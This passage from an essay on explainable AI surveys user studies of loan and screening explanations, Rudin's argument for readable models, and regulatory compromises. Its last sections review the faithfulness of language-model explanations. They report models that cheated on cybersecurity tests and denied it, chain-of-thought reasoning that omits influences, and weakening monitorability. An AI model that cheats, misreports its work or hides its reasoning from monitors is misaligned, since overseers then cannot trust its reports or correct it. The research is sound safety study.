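Experiments have not shown that either attributions or counterfactuals are generally better for non-experts. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. Participants rated counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions. Neither kind improved accuracy enough to pass the study's strict statistical threshold. Exploratory analysis suggested that counterfactuals did help, mostly when the AI was wrong, when a lender most needs help. If that holds up, counterfactuals were more useful than attributions even though participants found them harder to understand.

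A small change in an explanation's format may matter as much as the choice of method. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Some saw feature importance scores, some a single counterfactual, and some an *interval counterfactual*, which gives a range for each input. For the refused loan applicant, an interval might read "debts anywhere up to €9,300 and an income anywhere from €24,000 to €34,000".

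Only people shown intervals estimated prices significantly better than those given no explanation. They also let the AI decide more often when they had full information about the house, which was sensible here because people tended to make larger errors on their own. The explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, so Röber and colleagues go too far in calling intervals clearly superior. No type of explanation made people better at predicting the AI's output for a new house.

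### Empty explanations

A *placebic* explanation has the form of a reason but no content, such as "We refused your application because our system found it unsuitable." Such explanations sometimes work, which could give lenders an easy way to satisfy customers. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews a study of a system recommending healthy choices, in which empty explanations changed trust as much as real ones did. In another study, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation.

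The effect is not reliable, though. The same review describes an experiment in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised the trust that people reported, even in a very bad classifier, and they lowered it for a highly accurate one. People who can see a system's mistakes for themselves may be hard to fool, but a refused applicant sees only one decision and has no record of mistakes to judge the system by.

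Testing what people can do with an explanation detects an empty one more reliably than asking how they feel about it. *Beyond Satisfaction* also reports that people did significantly better on chess puzzles after explanations they could act on than after empty ones. Many newer studies still rely on ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their understanding and trust higher when charts explaining an AI's decisions came with text written by a language model, but fluent, false text might have raised those ratings too.

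### Following wrong advice

Explanations can also make people follow an AI when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people each decided ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also consult explanations on a dashboard or in a chat. The table shows how often participants kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they changed a wrong one when the AI was right.

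| What participants saw | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Switched to correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% |
| Scripted chat that prompted them to weigh the evidence | 26% | 52% |
| Chat with a language model | 11% | 48% |

Every kind of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer. Only the plain scripted chat reliably helped them accept correct advice. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy between 62% and 67% in all groups. People who talked to the language model took the longest, about an hour on average, and understood the least about which features mattered.

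*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that a language model's explanations of its own answers increased people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. Sources increased reliance on correct answers but reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions both give readers something to check, which a coherent explanation without sources does not.

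Explanations do not always make people measurably worse at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. But the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, because their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between the two cases.

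These experiments concern people who use an AI's advice about somebody else. A refused applicant has reason to doubt the decision, so misplaced trust is a bigger danger for the loan officer whose review is supposed to protect the applicant. The officer may also prefer not to see the explanation. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) put participants in the role of lenders. When explanations showed that the AI penalised female or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for predictions but avoided the explanations.

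A chatbot can help people understand explanations if it corrects their misunderstandings. Xuan and colleagues built one that told people when the explanation on the screen couldn't answer their question and why, then showed them an explanation that could. After using it, participants recognised 65.7% of the questions that a SHAP chart couldn't answer, up from 28.7%. For a curve showing how the score responds to one input, the figure rose from 16.4% to 60.6%. With a version that only pointed out the limits, the figures were 49.7% for the SHAP chart and 34.3% for the curve.

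Participants took this test without the chatbot, so they had learned something. Part of what they learned may have been to answer "cannot tell", which was the right answer to six of the ten questions, but their answers to the other four improved too. The experiment did not measure whether they could find a wrong decision or resist bad advice.

### Contesting a decision

No controlled trial appears to have compared how many people overturn a wrong decision when given different explanations. Such a trial would need real decisions, or at least a realistic appeal. A simpler first study could build on the experiment in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), which gave 235 people either a one-page card or a full report about a proposed AI system and had them write an email supporting or opposing it. Researchers could ask refused loan applicants to write a complaint and have a loan officer judge whether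 it identifies the real fault.

In the meantime, the best guidance comes from analysing what a successful challenge requires. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that an error can originate outside the model's internal logic. If the bank recorded €18,000 of debt for someone who owes €8,000, even a perfect explanation of how the model treats €18,000 won't reveal the mistake.

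*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that LIME and counterfactuals are of limited value for contesting a decision because they describe how the model treats similar cases, which rarely gives a bank a reason to reverse its decision in a particular case. The paper identifies other evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards. An applicant could show that an input was wrong, that the model neglected evidence that should have outweighed the rest, or that equally good models produce different results for her.

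The applicant can find a wrong input if the letter lists her data. It is harder for her to notice that the algorithm ignored relevant evidence. Barely half of the FCA participants given the best explanation noticed that it had ignored a very high income. She cannot find out on her own that equally good models disagree about her application, because someone has to train those models and run her application through them.

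Few studies have tested explanations designed for European law, and those have not focused on lay recipients. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts explanations of a credit decision and asked what the GDPR would require of such explanations. Even the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information.

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, worries about the opposite kind of letter, one so agreeable that it calms people without helping them contest anything. The FCA results make this plausible, because the explanations that made people more confident also made them less likely to challenge the algorithm's faulty logic. Metikoš adds that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. That is debatable, because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires an explanation of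 the procedure "actually applied", but this requirement may make little difference to an applicant who can't check the letter.

### What a short letter leaves out

Any letter that an ordinary person will read has to leave something out. Whether an omission misleads depends on what the reader does next. If the refused applicant only wants to check that the bank has the right figure for her debts, a list of her data is enough. If she is deciding whether to reapply, three common omissions could mislead her.

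The *reference group* is the easiest to leave out, because it sounds like a technicality. If the letter lists SHAP's three deductions without the words "compared with a typical applicant", she will reasonably conclude that she must gain all 30 points. She needs only 20, because the typical applicant scores 10 points above the pass mark.

Leaving out *interactions* can hide a way to get approved. The bank would approve her if she had a typical income and payment record, even if she kept her debts. But adding SHAP's figures to her score gives only 43.5, so she would expect another refusal.

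*Uncertainty* matters most near the pass mark. If the bank retrained its model several times on slightly different samples of past loans, her score of 30 might move between 26 and 34, so every version would refuse her. Another applicant's score of 48 might move between 44 and 53, so some versions would approve him. Both receive the same letter, which deprives him of a possible ground for complaint. Loan officers need this information too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which showing people how uncertain an AI's output was helped them recognise unreliable advice or reduced their reliance on it.

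Adding one sentence can sometimes make the letter more faithful without making it harder to read. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) observes that readers naturally generalise from a counterfactual. Told that she would have passed with debts of €9,300, the applicant will assume that she would also have passed with €8,500, which may be false in a complex model. The paper proposes attaching a card that gives readers an interpretation valid for the particular model. If the bank has checked that this is true, it could write, "Any lower debt would also have led to approval."

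### Who should receive which account

Regulators could require lenders to give every refused applicant a simple, standard explanation. This would be cheap to produce and easy to compare, and applicants wouldn't need to know which questions to ask, but it could easily become a misleading shortcut, like the annual percentage rate (APR), a standard measure of the cost of borrowing. In an online experiment, the FCA found that people understood APR poorly but relied on it anyway. Many assumed that a low APR meant a low total cost, but a loan with a low rate can cost more in total if it runs for longer.

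*Layered* accounts begin with a short letter and offer more detail to anyone who wants it. This suits different readers, but extra layers don't necessarily correct a misreading of the first. When Xuan and colleagues gave their interviewees a dashboard with three explanations, it contained the answer to every question. But people tended to stick with the explanation they liked best and either treat the others as confirmation or ignore them. Each layer should therefore make clear which question it answers and which it doesn't. Companies may resist this, because participants who heard only about a SHAP chart's limits rated the chart as less detailed.

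Another approach is to *delegate* the examination to an expert or a public body. The expert receives the full technical account, and the citizen learns what the expert found and gets help with a challenge. This fits the findings of *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma et al., 2025), in which people affected by automated decisions wanted to make sense of them with others, get support in contesting them, and know who was responsible. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr et al., 2026) presents an interface with which social counsellors can understand and challenge a system that detects welfare fraud.

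Delegation comes closest to resolving the conflict between faithfulness and comprehension, because no single document has to achieve both. It also requires the most resources. Metikoš warns that data protection authorities are already overwhelmed, and that companies could use referrals to them as a way to delay. A counsellor without access to the model would also have only the letter that the applicant received.

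Consumer research by the FCA found that 16% of consumers already use AI to support their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain, simplify and compare information. A chatbot can put a bank's refusal letter into plainer words, but it cannot verify the bank's reasons from the letter alone.

The remaining position is that the bank should *justify* the decision instead of describing the model. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contesting a decision requires access to its rationale as well as to the system. "Your debts lowered your score" describes the model. A justification would also explain why the bank thinks it is fair to refuse people for that reason: "Borrowers with debts above half their income fail to repay twice as often, and we do not lend at that level of risk." The applicant can dispute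 this without understanding statistics, for instance by pointing out that most of her debt is a student loan with no fixed repayments.

Justification directs the applicant's attention to whether the rule is sound, which many FCA participants neglected to consider once they saw the rule. But it can mislead her if it replaces description altogether. A bank whose model penalised her postcode could write an excellent defence of refusing people with high debts. The justification has to address the factors the model used, so somebody still has to establish what those were.

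### Educating the reader

Another remedy is to leave the explanation as it is and teach people to read it. Article 4 of the AI Act includes a duty on AI literacy, but it covers only the staff of providers and deployers and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf, and the EU softened it in 2026. A bank might train its loan officers under this duty, which could make them less likely to follow wrong advice, but loan applicants would have to learn elsewhere.

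General education also may not protect people from misunderstanding explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people without a scientific or technical background understood the explanations better the more education they had, but people with such a background understood them less well the more education they had. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which data scientists widely misused the tools for interpreting models. Their own chatbot shows that brief, specific teaching can work. Participants spent about seven minutes asking it questions about the kind of explanation they were going to see, then took the test immediately. It is unknown whether they would remember the lesson if they received a real refusal a year later.

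## Should regulators allow models that cannot be explained?

Applicants would need less help with post hoc explanations if lenders used models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that anyone who makes high-stakes decisions about people should use such models. Her main reasons were that post hoc explanations are unreliable and that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy.

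### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation that matched a model's calculation in every case could replace the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the rest, and an applicant can't tell whether it is wrong in hers.

Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may give false reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as an input, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

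The evidence on LIME and SHAP supports this premise, but Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" goes too far, because some explanations, such as counterfactuals, can be exactly true.

For the second premise, Rudin compares COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS and the list had similar error rates. A computer found the rules by minimising

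share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the program found the best one in under a minute.

A short list also has practical advantages. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-entry form, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. A judge who can read the three rules will also see that they ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

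The comparison provides little evidence about neural networks, however. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and people could probably read it if the company published it. The example is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin also cites studies of reoffending in which readable models and standard machine learning were about equally accurate.

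### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin's second premise was mainly about tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns with meaningful headings, such as loan applications. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were slightly less accurate.

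The newest results are less favourable. TabArena is a public benchmark that compares prediction methods on 51 datasets, and *TabAbax* (2026) reports its standings in November 2026. The third column of the table shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, on average. The benchmark's own error measures are more technical, so the last column roughly illustrates this difference as a number of mistakes.

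| Method | Readable? | Average error reduction from switching to the best method | Mistakes for every 100 by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2, a tabular foundation model | No | 3.3% | 103 |
| XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting | No | 18.1% | 122 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Largely | 21.2% | 127 |
| Linear model | Yes | 34.6% | 153 |

An *explainable boosting machine* is a generalised additive model whose curves are fitted with boosted trees. In this illustration it makes only about 4% more mistakes than XGBoost, so a bank that now uses gradient boosting might lose little accuracy by switching. This result fits Rudin's premise well.

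The premise fits much less well when the competitor is a *tabular foundation model*, a large neural network trained on many other tables before it sees the bank's. The readable model then makes about 23% more mistakes. The gap is also growing because competitors have improved, while the readable model has not become worse. According to *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the best method's error was 15.0% lower than the explainable boosting machine's in June 2025 and 21.2% lower in November 2026.

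These are averages, so a bank would have to repeat the comparison on its own loans. The benchmark also uses what *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) calls "IID" datasets, in which the test cases resemble the training cases, so the results don't show which model would perform better in a recession.

Rudin also replies that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss the main benefit of readable models. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team made much larger gains because they could read the results, which helped them find and correct problems in the data. But a bank could use a readable model to clean its data and then train an opaque one on the cleaned data. Readable models may catch up in other ways. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), a neural network that shows the separate effect of each input performed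 about as well as a similar network that does not.

The premise fails most clearly for images and language. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models do badly where interactions between features dominate, and that decision trees cannot outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. A pixel is one such feature, because its brightness means little on its own and the model must combine it with thousands of others. The meaning of a word likewise depends on the words around it.

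Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into deep neural networks. For example, a network can compare parts of a new scan with parts of earlier ones. A radiologist could then see which earlier tumour the network matched to a shadow, but not why it matched them.

A rule requiring readable models would also need to define "readable", and *No silver bullet* points out that no rigorous definition exists. A lender could present a decision tree with 20 levels as readable. A readable model would also not guarantee that lay people understand the decision, since they understood explanations least well when they saw the model itself. It would only ensure that whoever writes the refusal letter can find out the true reasons.

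### The argument from outcomes

Doctors don't need to know how a treatment works to use it well, as the history of aspirin shows. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* summarises an argument by Watson and colleagues that the same applies to AI, and that doctors should use whichever model gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can interpret it.

A large Swedish trial of breast screening is an example of such evidence. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as usual. In the other, a neural network first rated the risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk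 cases and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's help.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the trial's main outcome, because these *interval cancers* include the ones that screening missed. The researchers decided in advance that AI would pass if the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20% in the rate of these cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women who had them.

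Even so, no explanation of the network could have provided this evidence, because an accurate account of its calculations would not have shown how radiologists would react to them. The trial tested the software together with the radiologists who used it. If they had trusted it too much and overlooked cancers that it rated as low-risk, more interval cancers would have appeared.

### What trials and explanations each miss

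A trial's result may not hold at other sites. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays very well until researchers tried it at other sites. It had learned to recognise images from an X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk. A trial in the first hospital might have gone well, because images from that machine were more likely to show ill patients. An explanation that highlighted the machine's mark on the image could have shown that the network was relying on it.

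Testing in several hospitals can also expose a shortcut. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI system's performance held up across five screening services and about 116,000 cases. This is good evidence that it would hold up in a similar sixth service. But if the system had failed in one of the five, the developer would have needed to know the cause to predict where else it would fail.

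Some failures would be hard to find by explaining the model. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a study in which radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. They detected 81% of the cancers without AI but 75% with it. The developers had calibrated the software for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The problem was that the software did not match the setting, and an explanation of a single scan would probably not have revealed that.

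Trials are least informative about unlawful treatment of an individual. Suppose a bank randomly divides 100,000 applications between its old model and a new one, and the default rate is 5% under the old model and 4% under the new one. The new model could still have refused one applicant because of her ethnicity. Comparing refusal rates between ethnic groups might raise suspicion, but it would not show what happened in her case. To find that out, someone has to change the relevant inputs in her application and run the model again.

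Lending also gives weaker evidence about outcomes than screening does. The Swedish researchers could look for later cancers in women whose scans had seemed clear. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its mistaken refusals don't appear in its default rate. It could estimate how common they are by lending to a random sample of applicants the model would refuse, but few banks would want to do this on a large scale.

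A hospital and its patient both want to find any cancer, but much of the benefit from a more accurate credit model goes to the bank. This weakens the case for asking applicants who are refused credit to give up an explanation in return for accuracy.

### What two citizens' juries preferred

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in England that considered this trade-off in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each jury had 18 members, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses, discussing four scenarios and voting. The organisers chose jurors who broadly matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and paid each of them £500.

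In every scenario, the jurors chose between three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully. System B matched the expert and could identify the important factors but not explain how they mattered. System C was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation.

| Scenario | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation |
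|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, jurors wanted rejected candidates to learn how to improve, and doubted there was always one best person for a job. In criminal justice, many thought explanations were essential to fairness, and some distrusted the data.

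The jurors had to assume that more explanation meant less accuracy. If Rudin is right about predicting reoffending, those who chose System A in the criminal justice scenario may have accepted an unnecessary loss of accuracy. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. Those who spoke about medical uses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those who spoke about recruitment worked for agencies that would use the system, and nobody spoke as a rejected candidate.

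Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should avoid a categorical right to explanation and set different rules for different fields. The jurors' votes support this, although 36 people are a small sample and none of them considered a loan. Recruitment is the scenario closest to lending, because a rejected candidate and a refused borrower both want to know what to change. In that scenario, 27 of the 36 jurors gave up some accuracy for at least a partial explanation.

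### The financial supervisors' middle course

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise between banning opaque models and accepting them on performance alone. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing their performance in various scenarios. If the complex model was "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could allow it even though it didn't fully meet the standard for explainability.

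This waiver would apply only if the model's shortfall against the standard was limited, and the supervisor would consider the risk of the model's use. The bank would also need safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results, continuous monitoring and human oversight. A *circuit breaker* would stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

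The paper suggests tighter limits for models that calculate *regulatory capital*, the money from shareholders and certain other investors that a bank must have to absorb losses. A bank needs more capital when its loans are riskier, so a model that underestimates risk leaves the bank with too little. Supervisors could allow opaque models only for certain categories of risk, or impose a stricter *output floor*, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement.

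Suppose the standard method values a bank's risk-weighted assets at €100 billion and the bank's own model values them at €60 billion. Under the international Basel III rules, the bank must use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or €72.5 billion. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of the €4.8 billion its model implies. A floor of 85% for opaque models would raise the requirement to €6.8 billion. The floor limits the damage from a mistake in the model even if nobody finds it.

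Refused borrowers have no such protection. A bank could offer something similar by letting an opaque model approve applications but never refuse them. A readable model would then assess everyone else, so the bank could explain any refusal. The bank would lose some of the opaque model's benefit, because it could not use that model to turn away bad risks that the readable one missed. It would also have to check that the opaque model did not favour some groups in its approvals.

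The insurance supervisors' association, the IAIS, sets out a wider range of options, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Insurers could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional models. They could also deploy complex systems with tools such as SHAP, while recognising the limits of those tools. Where the risks are high or the tools inadequate, they could consider a simpler model. If a system can't be relied on in unfamiliar conditions, it should fail safely or pass the case to a person. For highly complex systems that are still hard to explain, insurers should consider human oversight and guardrails such as stricter data management.

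The last option is the most permissive, because the insurer keeps the opaque model and adds controls around it. Human oversight is a doubtful substitute for an explanation, since a claims handler who doesn't know why the system rejected a claim has little basis for overruling it. She can still check the documents and decide the claim herself if the insurer gives her enough time.

### Does this weaken the duty where it matters most?

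Under current guidelines, a model that is hard to explain tends to receive a higher risk rating and therefore face stricter requirements. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that explainability then matters most for the models that lack it. Critics could object that a waiver would excuse banks from explaining the models whose decisions people most need explained. Banks would also have less reason to develop readable alternatives.

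A strict explainability rule might not produce better explanations. A bank could abandon a model that manages risk well, or keep it and attach a post hoc explanation that satisfies the supervisor but isn't true. Openly granting a conditional waiver would at least be more honest. *Navigating the Neural Network* (Hammer, 2024) likewise proposes matching explainability requirements to the impact and risk of each financial use, and warns that explainability is "not a panacea".

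This reply is convincing for capital models and for fraud detection systems that only select transactions for an investigator, because the supervisor can limit or measure the harm without a full explanation. It is much weaker for refusals of credit or insurance, because consistency tests and circuit breakers can detect a model that has become erratic, but not one that consistently and unfairly refuses the same kind of applicant.

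A waiver from a financial supervisor could relax only the supervisor's own expectations about how well a bank understands its models. It could not remove an applicant's rights under the GDPR or Regulation B, which apply however complex the model is.

Rudin's proposals are closer to the supervisors' compromise than her title suggests. The stricter proposal would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Neither would forbid a black box that performs clearly better, and the weaker proposal resembles the comparison that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want banks to make.

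A bank that wants to keep its opaque model could easily rig the comparison with a readable one, for example by spending six months tuning the opaque model and an afternoon on the alternative. A supervisor could prevent this by giving an independent team the same data and a reasonable amount of time to build the best readable model it can.

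## What can "explainable" mean for large language models?

An independent team can build an interpretable alternative to an opaque credit model because both models use the same table of figures. No comparable alternative exists for a large language model, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which responds to text by generating more text.

Suppose a benefits office in the EU uses a language model to review claims. The model receives the office's instructions and a claimant's file of 12 documents, and drafts a recommendation. A caseworker then decides. In one case the draft recommends refusal because the claimant has savings of €11,400 and the limit is €10,000. The caseworker agrees and refuses the claim, and the claimant asks why.

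The office could ask the model for its reasons, read the text it generated before its answer, or consult researchers who study its internal activity. Each method can produce a different explanation of the same draft.

### Why the methods for tables don't carry over

SHAP needed only eight runs to explain the refused loan, because the model had three named inputs and each had a typical value. A 6,000-word file has no such list of inputs. If every word counts as an input, the number of combinations has about 1,800 digits. Words don't have typical values either, and deleting one doesn't provide a neutral substitute. For example, deleting "not" from "this money is not mine" reverses the sentence's meaning. Counterfactuals are also hard to apply, because someone has to define which altered file is closest to the real one.

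As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, a language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and selects one by a random draw, so the same file can lead to different drafts. If the model recommends refusal in 83 runs out of 100, the office can sensibly ask what makes refusal likely, but any single recommendation also depends partly on the draw. Switching off the draw makes the output more repeatable, but the probabilities remain just as hard to explain.

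Finally, people use the same language model for many tasks. A bank can describe its credit model by averaging over past applicants. But a language model that reads benefit claims may also write software and translate recipes, so there is no obvious population to average over. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's financial regulator, which found a general lack of established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI. The regulator added that, for some new uses, firms may struggle even to find correct answers to test against.

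The office can still use part of the old approach if it asks only which documents make refusal more likely. It can treat each of the 12 documents as one input, remove them one at a time, and run the model 100 times for each, which takes 1,200 runs. Trying every combination of documents would take 409,600. The office would learn that the bank statement mattered, but not how the model interpreted it.

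### The model's own account

Asking the model is the easiest option, and the reply will be fluent. But if the caseworker asks a week later in a new session, the model has only the file and the draft, with no record of the earlier computation. So its answer is a reconstruction, much like the guess of a colleague who had read the same documents.

Researchers usually test a model's explanations of its answers by adding a hint to a question. For example, a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, and the researchers ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions it. If 40 answers change and 10 of the explanations mention the hint, the model disclosed the hint 25% of the time. The researchers also have to allow for answers that would have changed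 without the hint, through random variation in the model's output.

In early tests, models rarely mentioned what had influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported an answer biased in this way, and only one mentioned the bias. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that an ordinary DeepSeek model, which explained itself within its answer, mentioned the hint 7% of the time.

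Another experiment tested more directly whether a model can report on its own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept in Claude Opus 4.1 and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Even under the best conditions, it detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. The result can't be dismissed as luck, but the model's reports are far too unreliable for an office to depend on.

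Models' accounts of their own behavior may be least reliable when the truth is unwelcome. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a more favourable result from Mayne and colleagues, who evaluated 18 frontier models and concluded that models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do. This is compatible with the poor results on hints, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the deciding factor in one claimant's case.

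### Visible reasoning

Many newer models generate intermediate text, called *visible reasoning* or chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a better explanation because it comes first and may have helped to produce the answer.

One reason to take a model's written reasoning seriously is structural. To produce each token, a language model passes information through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that information from a later layer can return to an earlier one only through the text the model has written, so that text serves as working memory. The model has to use it for any task that needs a long enough series of steps.

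Visible reasoning scores higher on the hint test than ordinary explanations do, but its rates are still not high. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mentioned the hint 59% of the time. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint and found average rates of 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1's two scores differ by 20 percentage points, so the rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Developers have since replaced both models several times. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's recent evaluations still find unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. They also report that OpenAI's recent evaluations suggest GPT-6 Astra is less faithful than a previous model in some scenarios.

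*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates two questions that such tests can address: why a model gave an answer (*influence*) and what steps it took (*process*). The argument about working memory mostly supports answers about process. A prejudice against a foreign surname is an influence, and it needs no working, so it could tilt a recommendation within a single step even if every line of the visible reasoning dealt correctly with savings and limits. Unfortunately, a refused claimant is likely to care most about such influences.

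The hint test also detects only one way for visible reasoning to be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman describe three, each with its own test:

| What may be wrong with the text | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| It justifies an answer that the model had already settled on | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs to generate text, but the words don't reflect the computation | Alter the text and check whether the answers get worse as expected |
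| The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the text without changing its apparent meaning, and check whether performance drops |

### Reasoning that is not written down

Visible reasoning cannot explain work that a model does without it, and models can do more and more work without it. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

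Part of the evidence comes from mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. Both times are estimates of difficulty. A clerk can compare a bank balance with a limit in a few seconds, so a model may not need its visible reasoning at all for much routine administration.

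AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the results don't show how often they omit things in ordinary use.

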